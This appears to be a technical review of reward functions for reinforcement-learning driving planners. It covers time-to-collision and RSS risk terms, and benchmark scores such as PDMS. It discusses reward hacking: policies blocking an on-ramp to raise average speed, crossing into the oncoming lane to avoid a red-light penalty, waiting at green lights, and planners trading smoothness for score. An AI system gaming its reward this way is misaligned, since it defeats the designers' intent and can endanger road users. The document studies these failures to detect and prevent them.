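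Fifty points looks large beside terms that never exceed 1, but the policy collects rewards 25 times a second. A car that keeps the ideal gap earns up to 37.5 points per second, so a crash costs about as much as 1.3 seconds of good following. A crash also ends the drive. With the study's discount of 1% per step, the future rewards that the policy loses are worth up to 150 points, three times the penalty itself. (The reward formula also lists a weight of 50 for collisions. If the training code multiplied the two numbers, the penalty was −2,500 and dominated everything else.)

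The reward for keeping a good gap also differs from the 2019 version. Headway in seconds grows without limit as a car slows to a stop, which makes it a poor target at traffic lights. Kumar and colleagues instead reward a gap of 2 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 s at its current speed. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) had already combined a time gap at high speed with a minimum distance at low speed.

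However, the new curve is much flatter. A car at half the ideal distance still gets 79% of the maximum gap reward, compared with 28% for a car at half the ideal headway under the 2019 formula. This weakens the term meant to prevent tailgating.

A separate rule makes up for this. If the gap falls below a calculated safe distance, the car brakes at its maximum of 4 m/s², whatever the policy chose. At equal speeds, the safe distance is what the car covers in 1.5 s, only 2 m less than the ideal gap in the reward. The rule would therefore prevent tailgating even if the policy had learned to tailgate from the reward.

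The controller had no collisions when following 63 recorded lead vehicles from central Athens. It also avoided hitting a simulated lead vehicle that braked at 6 m/s², harder than the controller itself could brake, and ran no red lights in 128 simulated approaches. These results are more informative than a TTC score because they count collisions and red-light violations directly. But Kumar and colleagues did not test the policy without the braking rule or train one without the TTC term, so it is unclear which of the two prevented the collisions. The controller's TTC distribution was close to that of the human drivers and was better only above 16 s, where the TTC term is always 0. The clearest differences from the human drivers were that the controller followed more closely and drove more smoothly.

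A second study, *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026), applied the reward to highway driving and added a term for fuel efficiency. It compared the trained policy with the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula used to represent human drivers. Replacing all the human drivers with the policy raised lane capacity from 1,596 to 1,716 vehicles per hour (7.5%), and the policy was about 29% more fuel-efficient above 50 km/h.

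The paper concludes that these gains do not compromise safety, but it does not report collision counts or TTC values for the trained policy. Its results give some reason to check that conclusion. At maximum flow, the number of vehicles per kilometre rose from 45 to 50 while their average speed fell from about 35 to 34 km/h, so the extra capacity came from vehicles driving about 2 m closer together. This may be safe for a computer with fast reactions, but if the spacing were unsafe, a TTC term could not detect this.

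A TTC penalty can also make a policy too cautious, because a stationary car never closes in on anything. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator in which many cars learn at once, caps its TTC penalty and also penalizes speeds below 1 m/s, so that policies do not learn to stop and wait. Designers of such rewards have to balance TTC against other terms, and the learned policy depends on that balance.

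### A risk field based on RSS

RSS does not need a headway term to discourage tailgating, because its safe distance is positive even at equal speeds. The 2024 review by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner suggested RSS as a more transparent way to define safety, and their 2025 junction experiment, *Balancing Progress and Safety*, added it to the reward. The added risk term prevented many collisions but sent more cars off the road, and the details of the reward help explain both effects.

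Abouelazm and colleagues arrange the driver's goals in a hierarchy. Events that end the drive come first. Leaving the road costs 50 points, a collision costs between 25 and 50 depending on speed, and reaching the goal earns 25 or 50 depending on how well the car is positioned in its lane. At every other moment the policy receives a weighted sum:

- A broken traffic rule costs 1 point.
- Progress and risk both have a weight of 1.
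- Driving style, meaning a suitable speed and a central position in the lane, has a weight of 0.25.
- Comfort has a weight of 0.0625.

They scale each of these goals to a range of size 1 so that a designer can read the priorities from the weights. However, two reward terms with the same range can still vary by very different amounts in real driving.

The risk term considers whichever vehicle or obstacle currently poses the greatest risk. Half of its weight goes to a fixed clearance of 2 m lengthways and 0.5 m sideways. For vehicles in the same or the opposite direction, the other half depends on the RSS distance. If z is the clearance to a car directly ahead divided by the distance that RSS requires, the penalty is

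1 ÷ (1 + z⁴)⁴

which is 1 at the point of contact, 0.78 at half the required distance and 0.06 at the full distance. Abouelazm and colleagues assume a response time of only 0.3 s and a top speed of 6 m/s. For two cars at that speed, the RSS formula then requires 7.4 m. A policy that follows at 4 m can reduce its penalty by dropping back, and the penalty changes smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold.

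For vehicles on crossing paths, the TTC calculation assumes that both accelerate towards each other, and the penalty grows logarithmically as TTC falls from 7 s to 0.7 s, then stays constant. Crossing vehicles account for much of the danger at a junction without traffic lights. The experiment therefore tests a mixture of RSS and TTC, so its results are weak evidence that RSS makes a better reward than TTC.

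The policies drove from camera and lidar data in the CARLA simulator. They were trained at seven junctions and tested at three others, with three levels of traffic. The paper reports that collisions fell by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards. This figure matches the average drop in percentage points against the stronger baseline, which had every reward term except risk. Adding the risk term reduced that baseline's collisions by about 42% in relative terms.

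The average change in how drives ended, compared with the same baseline, gives a less flattering picture:

| Outcome | Without the risk term | With the risk term | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 50.7% | 29.6% | −21.1 |
| Left the road | 0.1% | 9.7% | +9.6 |
| Ran out of time | 0.6% | 0.0% | −0.6 |
| Reached the goal | 48.6% | 60.7% | +12.1 |

For every 100 collisions that the risk term removed, about 45 more drives ended off the road. A likely reason is that steering away from other vehicles reduces the risk penalty at every step, while the penalty for leaving the road applies only once the car has left it. The policy had no incentive to leave the road rather than crash, since the penalty for leaving the road is at least as large as for any collision. *SceneFactory* applies a second TTC penalty to the edges of the road, which may help by penalizing the policy before it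 leaves the road.

This is a better test than most of the car-following studies because it measures collisions and departures from the road, which matter in themselves, and its baselines used the same network, training method and number of training steps. The cars with the risk term also didn't simply slow down, since their average speed was slightly higher than the baseline's in light traffic and slightly lower in heavy traffic. But all three rewards also penalize collisions and departures from the road, and none of the baselines had a plain TTC or headway term. Nearly 30% of drives still ended in a collision, so the result may be weak evidence about planners that already drive well.

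Other rewards have since used RSS. For example, the reward in *PALCAS* (2026), a lane-change system, has a safety term that combines longitudinal and lateral RSS distances. None of the experiments described so far trained otherwise identical policies on TTC and on RSS, so the arguments for choosing one over the other are still based mainly on their formulas.

### Training with and without a TTC term

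*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, using three policies with the same network and the same training data, taken from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The first policy's reward only penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The second also rewarded progress along the route. The third added terms for comfort and the speed limit, and a TTC penalty that rises from 0 at 1.5 s to 0.2 at collision.

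The additions made almost no difference to how well the policies drove. Over three training runs each, accuracy on the validation scenes averaged 96.73%, 97.26% and 97.44%. The last gain, 0.18 points, is smaller than the variation of about 0.35 points between individual runs. Either the policies had already learned most of what the TTC term could add from the collision penalty, or the term was too small and started too late to matter.

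In a closer look at 50 scenes, eight drives by the policy with the TTC term ended early because it hit something or left the road, compared with none for the policy that had only the progress term. If the two policies were equally good, a split of eight to none would occur less than 1% of the time. Eight failures are also hard to reconcile with the validation results, since an accuracy of 97% suggests one or two failures in 50 scenes. The sample could be unusual or the particular network a poor one, and the comfort and speed terms could be responsible instead of TTC, so the result is only a warning that adding a TTC term doesn't guarantee fewer crashes.

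The TTC penalty did shift the network's attention (the weight it assigns to each part of its input) towards other road users, from 4.2% without the penalty to 5.6% with it. Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest using such measurements to check whether a reward has the intended effect. In this case, more attention to other vehicles did not come with measurably better driving, so measuring attention is a poor substitute for counting crashes.

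TTC had a clearer effect in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), which trained policies to move a car into a platoon, a line of automated cars driving close together. Without a TTC penalty in the reward, collision rates were relatively high when the platoon's lane was busy. The researchers then left the penalty out of the reward and used the same TTC limits as an external check, which allows the car to change lanes only if TTC to the relevant vehicles is at least 2 s and to adjust its speed only if TTC is at least 1 s.

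With the check in place, collisions fell to between 0 and 0.1%, and the car joined the platoon in 91.6% to 96.9% of attempts. The car abandoned the manoeuvres that would have ended in a collision. Other rewards can outweigh a TTC penalty, but a policy cannot override the check.

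## Training experiments that compare a proxy with the intended outcome

Because gaming does not show up in the reward itself, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real task metrics separately during training.

When the reward and the task metrics conflict, the bad behaviour may earn more reward than good driving would, in which case the designer has to change the reward. It is also possible that good driving would earn more but training never found it, and then a better training method may be enough. Designers can often tell which explanation is right by calculating the reward for the intended behaviour.

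### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made one of the first systematic comparisons. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulations, and then nine proxies, each faulty in one of three ways. A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes the right goals but gives one of them too little importance. It uses the wrong concept if it replaces a goal with a different one, for example by rewarding average speed instead of short commuting times. Its scope is too narrow if it measures only part of the area or period that matters. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

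Neural networks of very different sizes were trained on each proxy. The table shows whether the true reward fell as network size increased and, if so, whether it fell abruptly.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | weights | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | weights | yes | yes |
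| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | scope | yes | yes |
| Epidemic policy | Penalises health costs too little | weights | no | no |
| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | concept | yes | yes |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | weights | no | no |
| Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | concept | no | no |
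| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces total cost | concept | yes | no |

Proxies with the wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and proxies with the wrong concepts did harm in three out of four. Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that replacing or omitting a goal is riskier than underweighting it. PDMS omits some goals, such as stopping at red lights, and its scope is limited to a four-second window.

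Training length and how finely the policy could control its actions also mattered. In the Atari game, underweighting smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but the true reward eventually fell with longer training. This supports Knox and colleagues' suspicion that designers miss loopholes by testing a reward in short training runs. In one traffic experiment, giving the policy finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant.

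### The blocked on-ramp

In one of the traffic simulations, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. The policy controls the acceleration of the automated cars, and the other cars follow a standard formula for human driving. The intended outcome is short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy rewards average speed.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which raised the average speed. For example, if there are 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp, and the 2 merge and every car slows to 20 m/s, the average is 20 m/s. If the 2 stay stopped on the ramp, the other 20 can drive at 25 m/s and the average is 22.7 m/s. A stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, so it can lower the average only by a limited amount, but its commuting time grows without limit.

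Blocking the ramp therefore yields a higher reward than merging, which is a flaw in the reward function. The smaller networks probably behaved better only because they had not found the higher-scoring behaviour. The behaviour also changed suddenly as network size increased, so tests of a slightly smaller network would have given little warning.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 simulated runs of each policy they checked. The correlation was positive in most cases, even where policies gamed the proxy. The exception was the on-ramp proxy, where it was negative, so this check would have caught the gaming there but missed it in other cases. Recorded traffic would have been less useful because, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp.

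Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy. For the on-ramp proxy, the detectors gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Driving around a red light

Sisask et al. found another loophole when they tested their self-play policies in the CARLA simulator. Their reward deducts up to 1 point when a car crosses a stop line at a red light, but the line spans only the lane that enters the junction. One policy learned to avoid the penalty by using the oncoming lane to get past the line.

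In an inspected sample of 110 of this policy's red-light violations, about 16% involved the loophole. In the other 84%, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line but before it had fully entered the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation and the training reward does not. Counting every violation as a use of the loophole would therefore overstate the gaming about sixfold.

The policy also ran stop signs, and the reward had no term for them. In 62% of the 117 violations reviewed, the car had no need to interact with anyone. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

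Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with about ten times as many parameters, ran very few red lights, although Sisask et al. believe that its reward treated red lights similarly. Larger networks therefore don't always exploit a loophole more. Sisask et al. suggest closing the loophole in their own reward with an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also suggests that a few targeted adjustments may be enough to restore near-optimal behaviour.

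### Waiting through a green light

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained a CARLA policy called Roach, whose reward became popular. Ten times a second, the policy receives

speed term = 1 − |speed − desired speed| ÷ 6

The desired speed is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls to 0 as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light, an idea from *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019). The reward also deducts 0.5 points per metre from the centre of the route, 1 point per radian of heading error, and 0.1 points for abrupt steering. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and deducts 1 point, plus another point for each m/s of the car's speed.

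| Situation | Speed term per step |
|---|---|
| Driving at 6 m/s on a clear road | 1 |
| Driving at 5 m/s on a clear road | 0.83 |
| Standing at a red light | 1 |
| Standing at a green light | 0 |

*CaRL* reported that some policies trained with the older reward, from Roach, learned to wait at green lights. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green for a short time, so these policies lost little by waiting for the next red light.

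Waiting is still not the best behaviour under this reward. If the light is green 20% of the time, a waiting car averages 0.8 points per step, while a perfect driver earns 1. But a policy early in training is far from perfect, and with Roach's discount of 1% per step, one that drives at the ideal speed but crashes about every 40 seconds does no better than one that waits. The early waiting was therefore a failure of learning, and many of the policies later stopped doing this.

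The reward included a safeguard that ended the drive with a 1-point penalty if the car stood still for more than 90 seconds. But 90 seconds is 900 steps, and at this discount a penalty that far ahead counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value.

Some trained policies showed a milder form of this behavior. One slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. *CaRL* presumes that the policy was trying to catch the next red light. The reward may have caused this, since a car that usually drives at 5 m/s earns more while standing at a red light than on the open road.

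Zhang and colleagues had already warned that Roach learns bad driving habits from the rule for the desired speed. On multi-lane roads, Roach slows down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the rule treats them as obstacles. It also tends to collide after right turns because the rule's detection area does not cover road users on the right. Longer training would not correct these mistakes, since they come from the reward.

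### Two rewards and two batch sizes

*CaRL* compared Roach's reward with a simpler one. Both experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method that updates a policy in small steps, each averaged over a batch of recent experience. Larger batches make it easier to spread the simulation over many processors. The table gives CARLA driving scores, which, like Bench2Drive's, combine route completion and infractions. Each figure is the mean of five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

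| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger batch, the policy trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes. Under this reward, good driving earns 1 per step and standing still on a clear road earns at most 0, but a policy that is still learning to drive can score lower than if it stood still. For example, if it moves at 3 m/s, 1 m from the centre of the route and 0.2 radians off the route's heading, it gets 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2. *CaRL* suggests that small batches can help a policy get past this stage because they produce noisier updates.

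It is less clear whether the policy had stopped improving or was just learning slowly. The researchers enlarged the batch by simulating four times as much driving before each round of updates, but apparently kept the total amount of driving the same, so the policy had fewer updates in which to learn. By the end it had started to accelerate but could not yet steer. The settings also seem to have omitted a feature of the original Roach training that encourages a blocked car to accelerate.

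CaRL's reward did well under the same conditions, so these details don't explain the difference. But Roach's reward did better at the smaller batch size, so an experiment with a single training setup could have supported either reward.

### How CaRL's reward works

At each step, the policy receives

reward = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Progress is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for a lesser fault:

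- Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets the factor to 0.
- Moving away from the lane centre lowers it gradually, to 0 at the lane marking.
- Speeding lowers it gradually, to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit.
- A predicted collision within one second, if everyone kept their present speed, sets it to 0.5 for the next 50 seconds.
- Breaking comfort limits lowers it to between 0.92 and 0.5, also for 50 seconds.

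A car that exceeds the speed limit by 4 km/h shortly after a time-to-collision (TTC) violation receives a quarter of the usual reward. It could stop and wait for the TTC penalty to expire, but discounting leaves a reward 50 seconds away with almost no value.

A major infraction, such as a collision, leaving the road, or running a red light or stop sign, ends the drive. T is an additional penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

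*CaRL* states three design principles. First, the total reward is finite. A route is worth 100 points however long it takes, so a car can't collect points by waiting. Second, the reward specifies what to do, not how, so it doesn't use a rule-based driver like the one that sets Roach's desired speed. Third, the behaviour that maximises the reward should also maximise the benchmark score.

The lane-centre penalty fits the second principle only loosely, but without it the policy learned to drive without regard to lanes. The third principle prevents a mismatch between the reward and the benchmark, but the benchmark can still differ from good driving.

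Like other scores based on route completion, the reward fails Knox and colleagues' preference check because it gives 49 points to a car that crashes halfway and 0 to a parked one. It discourages crashing by withholding the points for the rest of the route, so the deterrent weakens as the car nears its destination.

This caused a failure in nuPlan, a simulator with 15-second scenes taken from recorded traffic. A car can finish its route before the scene ends, and then it has no more reward to lose. As a result, policies drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. The researchers responded by giving 40 points for the route and spreading the other 60 over the 15 seconds, for as long as the car avoids a major infraction. A car that stops immediately then earns 60 points, while one that crashes halfway earns about 50, so the reward ranks them correctly. The reward is still lenient, because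 by the audit's break-even calculation, driving scores better than stopping unless more than 79% of drives end in a halfway crash.

### Results with more training

The researchers then increased training from 10 million to 300 million simulation steps and the batch size to 16,384. CaRL's driving score rose from 31 to 64. Roach scored 22, the imitation-learned planner PlanT scored 62, and PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with extra information about each test scenario, scored 73. CaRL's rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach.

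CaRL scored 42 points higher than Roach, but it also had 30 times as much training and a wider view of the road, so the lead can't be attributed to the reward alone. When each reward is used with its best batch size, the simple reward leads by only 4 points, which could be chance given the variation between runs. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it kept working as the batch size increased.

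Later tests suggest that CaRL is good at avoiding infractions but does not handle every maneuver well. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) found that CaRL had the best infraction score of the planners that receive exact information about their surroundings. However, it scored 18 out of 100 on left turns at traffic lights, the lowest of eight planners. Imitation learning has also improved, with *PlanT 2.0* (2025) matching the expert's performance on the benchmark that *CaRL* used.

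In nuPlan, *CaRL* also tested a reward that copies the simulator's own score. This reward adds terms for progress, TTC, speeding and comfort, using the benchmark's weights, instead of multiplying progress by penalties for the other three. With twice as much training, the overall score rose from 91.3 to 93.9, but collision avoidance stayed almost the same (97.4 before and 97.2 after). Comfort made the largest single contribution to the gain, rising from 89.1 to 97.1.

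The tuned policy scored slightly higher than a replay of the human drive, which scored 93.5. But much of the replay's shortfall came from the controller, the software that converts a path into steering and acceleration. With a more accurate controller, the same human drive scored 96.2.

In preliminary CARLA experiments, the additive reward made driving worse. A stationary car gets full marks for TTC, speed limits and comfort, which together carry 11 of the 16 points of weight. The same is true in nuPlan, but this weakness did not show up there because the car starts at the human driver's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops.

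### Simulated road users that stall

Stalling can also appear without reinforcement learning. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a system that generates road users' movements for testing automated cars. It learns from recorded traffic, and an engineer can then ask for behaviour with a higher return (total reward) for safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration.

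Despite its name, the speed return penalises speed, so it is highest for a road user that doesn't move. The table shows what happened when the researchers asked three versions of the system for a higher speed return. A road user counts as stalled when it moves less than 0.1 m in a tenth of a second.

| Version | Gain in return | Stalled | Speed relative to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 40,000 training steps | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
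| Later version, 200,000 steps | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% |
| Final version, 200,000 steps | 8.2 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

Measured by return alone, the early version was about six times as responsive as the final one, but the two physical checks showed that it achieved this by slowing or stalling road users. The fall in speed is the clearer sign, since about 65% of road users were stalled even in the final version, probably because many in the recordings were parked or waiting. A third check, the share of road users that left the road, barely differed between the versions.

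Lu and colleagues call the early version's stalling reward hacking, which occurs because the return does not distinguish calm driving from standing still. They present the final version's smoother safety thresholds as a remedy, but the later version still had the old thresholds and stalled hardly more than the final one. Longer training or other changes are therefore likelier explanations for the drop in stalling. In the same checks, when the researchers asked the final version for safer behaviour, stalling rose by only 0.9 percentage points and road users kept 97.9% of their recorded speed.

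A policy that often stalls may be exploiting its reward, or it may not have learned the task. In *CRRL* (2026), a PPO driving policy stood still for 27% of the time on a straight road, 36% at a roundabout and 67% at a T-junction. Many of its drives ended with a negative total reward, especially in the two harder settings, so the policy more likely failed to learn how to handle them than learned to raise its reward by standing still.

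## Tests of planners optimised for a benchmark score

The policies that blocked an on-ramp or waited at green lights had learned to drive from scratch. Most current planners learn to copy human driving before they train on a score, so they can already drive when score training begins, and any side effects are likely to be subtler. Zhu and colleagues looked for such effects in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (September 2026). They compared released versions of several planners from before and after optimisation, running both on the same scenes and measuring aspects of the driving that PDMS leaves out.

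Four of the planners were trained first by imitation learning and then by reinforcement learning (RL). *ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) pairs a vision-language model with a diffusion planner, a network that turns random noise into a path step by step, in versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters. It uses PDMS as the RL reward and adds a term that keeps the planner close to its imitation-trained version. *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds RL to another diffusion planner, DiffusionDrive, but keeps some imitation in the objective. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) trains its planner, Qwen-Drive, with a reward that weights progress, TTC and comfort 6, 4 and 2, where PDMS weights them 5, 5 and 2. It also rewards the planner for staying near the recorded human path. Rawal and colleagues trained the fourth planner, NoRD, mainly on PDMS.

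The original papers showed little sign of side effects. RL raised ReCogDrive's PDMS from 86.8 to 89.6 while its comfort score slipped from 100 to 99.8, and DiffusionDrive's PDMS rose from 88.1 to 91.2 with comfort at 99.9. Both collision scores moved by only 0.1 points, so neither planner became noticeably better at avoiding collisions. The gains came from leaving the road less often and making more progress. DiffusionDrive's progress score rose by 5.3 points. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 12 in PDMS, so that rise accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.1 points gained.

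### From a planned path to a score

Zhu and colleagues describe scoring as a chain of four steps:

score = aggregation(subscores(measurements(execution(plan))))

- **Execution.** A simulated controller and a simple vehicle model turn the planned positions, which are half a second apart, into the motion of a car.
- **Measurement.** The scorer calculates physical quantities from that motion, such as the highest jerk or the distance travelled in an oncoming lane.
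- **Subscores.** Each quantity becomes a value between 0 and 1. For most terms this is a pass or a fail.
- **Aggregation.** The PDMS formula combines the subscores.

In this chain, the controller, a threshold or a missing term can prevent a difference between two plans from affecting the score. Suppose a car that followed a plan exactly would reach a jerk of 6 m/s³ along its path, above the comfort limit of 4.13 m/s³. If the controller smooths the motion so that jerk peaks at 3 m/s³, the plan passes and gets the same comfort score as a plan with no jerk.

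These blind spots follow from the design of the score. Zhu and colleagues deliberately altered plans to measure the size of the blind spots, then checked whether planners optimised for the score had got worse in the ways it does not detect.

### Omission: driving on the wrong side of the road

PDMS has no term for driving direction. To test the effect of this, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans with the same speeds. One plan followed the centre line of the route, and the other ran 1.75 or 3.5 m to one side. They kept only pairs in which neither plan hit anything or left the drivable area, progress differed by less than 0.1 m, and the TTC and comfort scores were identical. They also used a map to confirm that the shifted plan went against the traffic.

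This left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The shifted plans travelled 8.8 m the wrong way on average, but PDMS differed by only about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If direction had been a gate, as it is in EPDMS, the same plans would have scored 0.80 lower. The formula already implied this result, so the test mainly confirms that no other term penalises wrong-way driving indirectly. It doesn't show how often a trained planner would drive like this.

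Some planners' direction scores fell slightly on the ordinary test scenes after RL. The smaller ReCogDrive's score fell from 98.0 to 96.7 out of 100, and DiffusionDrive's fell from 98.1 to 96.8. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a turning car can briefly cross an oncoming lane at a junction. With junctions excluded, the smaller ReCogDrive's score still fell from 99.3 to 98.2, more than doubling its shortfall from 100.

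TOAD provides a cleaner test. It searches at run time for a path with a higher predicted PDMS without changing the network's parameters, so the search must have caused any change in scores. On difficult scenes, one round of search raised the true PDMS of the path with the highest predicted PDMS by 0.8 points but lowered its direction score from 94 to 91.

TOAD does not normally drive the path with the best predicted score, because its search also penalises discomfort and distance from an anchor path. The car drives the search result only if its predicted score beats that of the planner's best proposal. After ten rounds, the path TOAD chose had a direction score of 93.1, compared with 90.6 for the path with the best prediction. In another version of TOAD, which searches on a score that includes direction, the search slightly improved direction compliance. This suggests that adding the missing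 term helps, although the two versions also differ in their networks and other weights.

### Thresholds: comfort limits that few plans exceed

PDMS includes comfort, but plans almost never fail the comfort checks. Zhu and colleagues recorded 410 failures in 291,504 evaluations (0.14%) across 24 planner configurations. On difficult scenes, whichever comfort measure came closest to its limit used only about a third of its permitted range on average, both for the two versions of DiffusionDrive and for the human drivers. One of the six comfort checks can never fail, because sideways acceleration is always zero in the simulated vehicle model.

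A term that nearly every plan passes is little help in choosing between plans. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, candidates from DiffusionDrive's second version tied for the highest PDMS. On average, 147 of the 800 candidates shared the top score in those scenes.

Among the tied paths, heading jitter ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians. Heading jitter measures how unevenly a path turns by adding up the sizes of the changes in turning from one half-second segment to the next. Headings of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 radians form a steady curve with a jitter of 0, while headings of 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 have a jitter of 0.4. The tied paths' peak sideways acceleration ranged from about 1 to 6.3 m/s², although the nominal comfort limit is 4.89. EPDMS's extra terms barely helped to separate the paths, leaving ties in 269 of the 450 scenes.

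Thresholds can also hide the effects of training. When Zhu and colleagues tested Plan-R1, the nuPlan planner with a fixed constant in its training updates, its comfort score was 99.9 before RL and 99.7 afterwards, a difference that could be chance. When they measured jerk directly, the average peak along the direction of travel had risen by 18%, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. Few passengers would object to that increase, but the comfort score would have hidden a much larger one too, because its jerk limit is more than four times the average peak after RL.

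An obvious remedy is to grade comfort on a continuous scale. Zhu and colleagues rescored DiffusionDrive's existing plans with three such scales. On the difficult scenes, the second version kept between 65% and 97% of its lead over the first, and the human drivers still scored higher than both. A finer scale recovers some of the lost information, but it is still applied to the car's motion after the controller has smoothed it.

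### Filtering: wobbles that the controller removes

To find out how much jitter the controller masks, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans before passing them to it. They replaced each planned position, except the first and last, with the average of itself and its two neighbours. For the second version of DiffusionDrive, this removed 70% of the heading jitter on the difficult NAVSIM scenes and 74% on another set of failure-prone scenes. It moved positions by about 0.4 m, yet PDMS changed by only −0.3 and +0.7 points out of 100, and neither change is distinguishable from zero.

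Qwen-Drive's plans vary more in speed than in direction. Reinforcement learning increased its average peak planned acceleration from 0.67 to 1.65 m/s², but the simulated car's peak acceleration fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28 m/s². Smoothing the planned speeds nearly halved the largest speed change and changed PDMS by only 0.02 points.

Whether such a plan is worse is debatable. If the real car's controller smooths it in the same way, passengers won't feel the wobble, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner working well with its controller is not a failure of the benchmark. The danger is that another controller will follow the plan more literally. The same study found that, in continuous driving, some planners' gains became losses when the car played back their plans directly.

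### Five planners before and after RL

The table gives averages for the 12,146 ordinary test scenes, with the value before RL on the left of each arrow. Scores are out of 100. The EPDMS row rescores the same plans with the newer formula. Smoothing distance is the greatest distance the averaging step moves a planned position, and tracking gap is the greatest distance between the plan and the simulated car.

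| Measure | ReCogDrive 2B | ReCogDrive 8B | DiffusionDrive | Qwen-Drive | NoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.9 → 90.3 | 88.1 → 90.9 | 87.9 → 90.5 | 73.8 → 84.6 |
| EPDMS | 83.4 → 85.4 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 71.5 → 81.2 |
| Driving direction | 98.0 → 96.7 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 94.6 → 96.3 |
| Lane keeping | 86.0 → 80.2 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 81.3 → 82.7 |
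| History comfort | 98.3 → 97.7 | 98.3 → 97.9 | 98.4 → 89.1 | 98.2 → 97.8 | 95.7 → 97.7 |
| Heading jitter (rad) | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| Smoothing distance (m) | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.39 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| Tracking gap (m) | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.58 → 0.98 | 0.58 → 1.24 | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

For both sizes of ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive, PDMS rose by about 3 to 4 points, but heading jitter more than doubled, the planners kept to their lanes less well, and the simulated car ended up further from the plan.

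DiffusionDrive's extra jitter is surprising because Zou and colleagues tried to avoid jagged paths during training. RL needs random variation to explore, but adding separate noise to each position makes the path jagged. They instead stretched or shrank the whole path by a random factor in each direction, which keeps it smooth. In their comparison, the planner scored 90.1 with this method and 89.7 with separate noise, but comfort was 99.9 either way. They therefore couldn't tell from the comfort score whether smoother exploration had led to smoother plans.

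The drop in DiffusionDrive's history comfort score is less certain than the other results, because Zhu and colleagues measured 89.1 while Zou and colleagues reported 97.8. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

Qwen-Drive had milder side effects. Its jitter rose by only 0.07 radians, its direction score did not clearly change, and its tracking gap shrank. The reward for staying near the human path may have helped. But ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive also had imitation terms in their objectives, so an imitation term alone is evidently not enough to keep side effects mild.

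How the metric is used in training may also matter. GTRS-Dense, a planner trained on PDMS labels without RL, scored 1.0 PDMS points higher than a version trained on expert driving. There was no clear difference in jitter, but its direction and lane-keeping scores were slightly lower.

### NoRD: score and driving improved together

NoRD's PDMS rose by 10.8 points, far more than that of any other planner in the table, and its direction, lane-keeping and history comfort scores all improved. Its plans also became smoother, and its tracking gap hardly changed. (Rawal and colleagues had reported a somewhat smaller gain of 9.0 points.)

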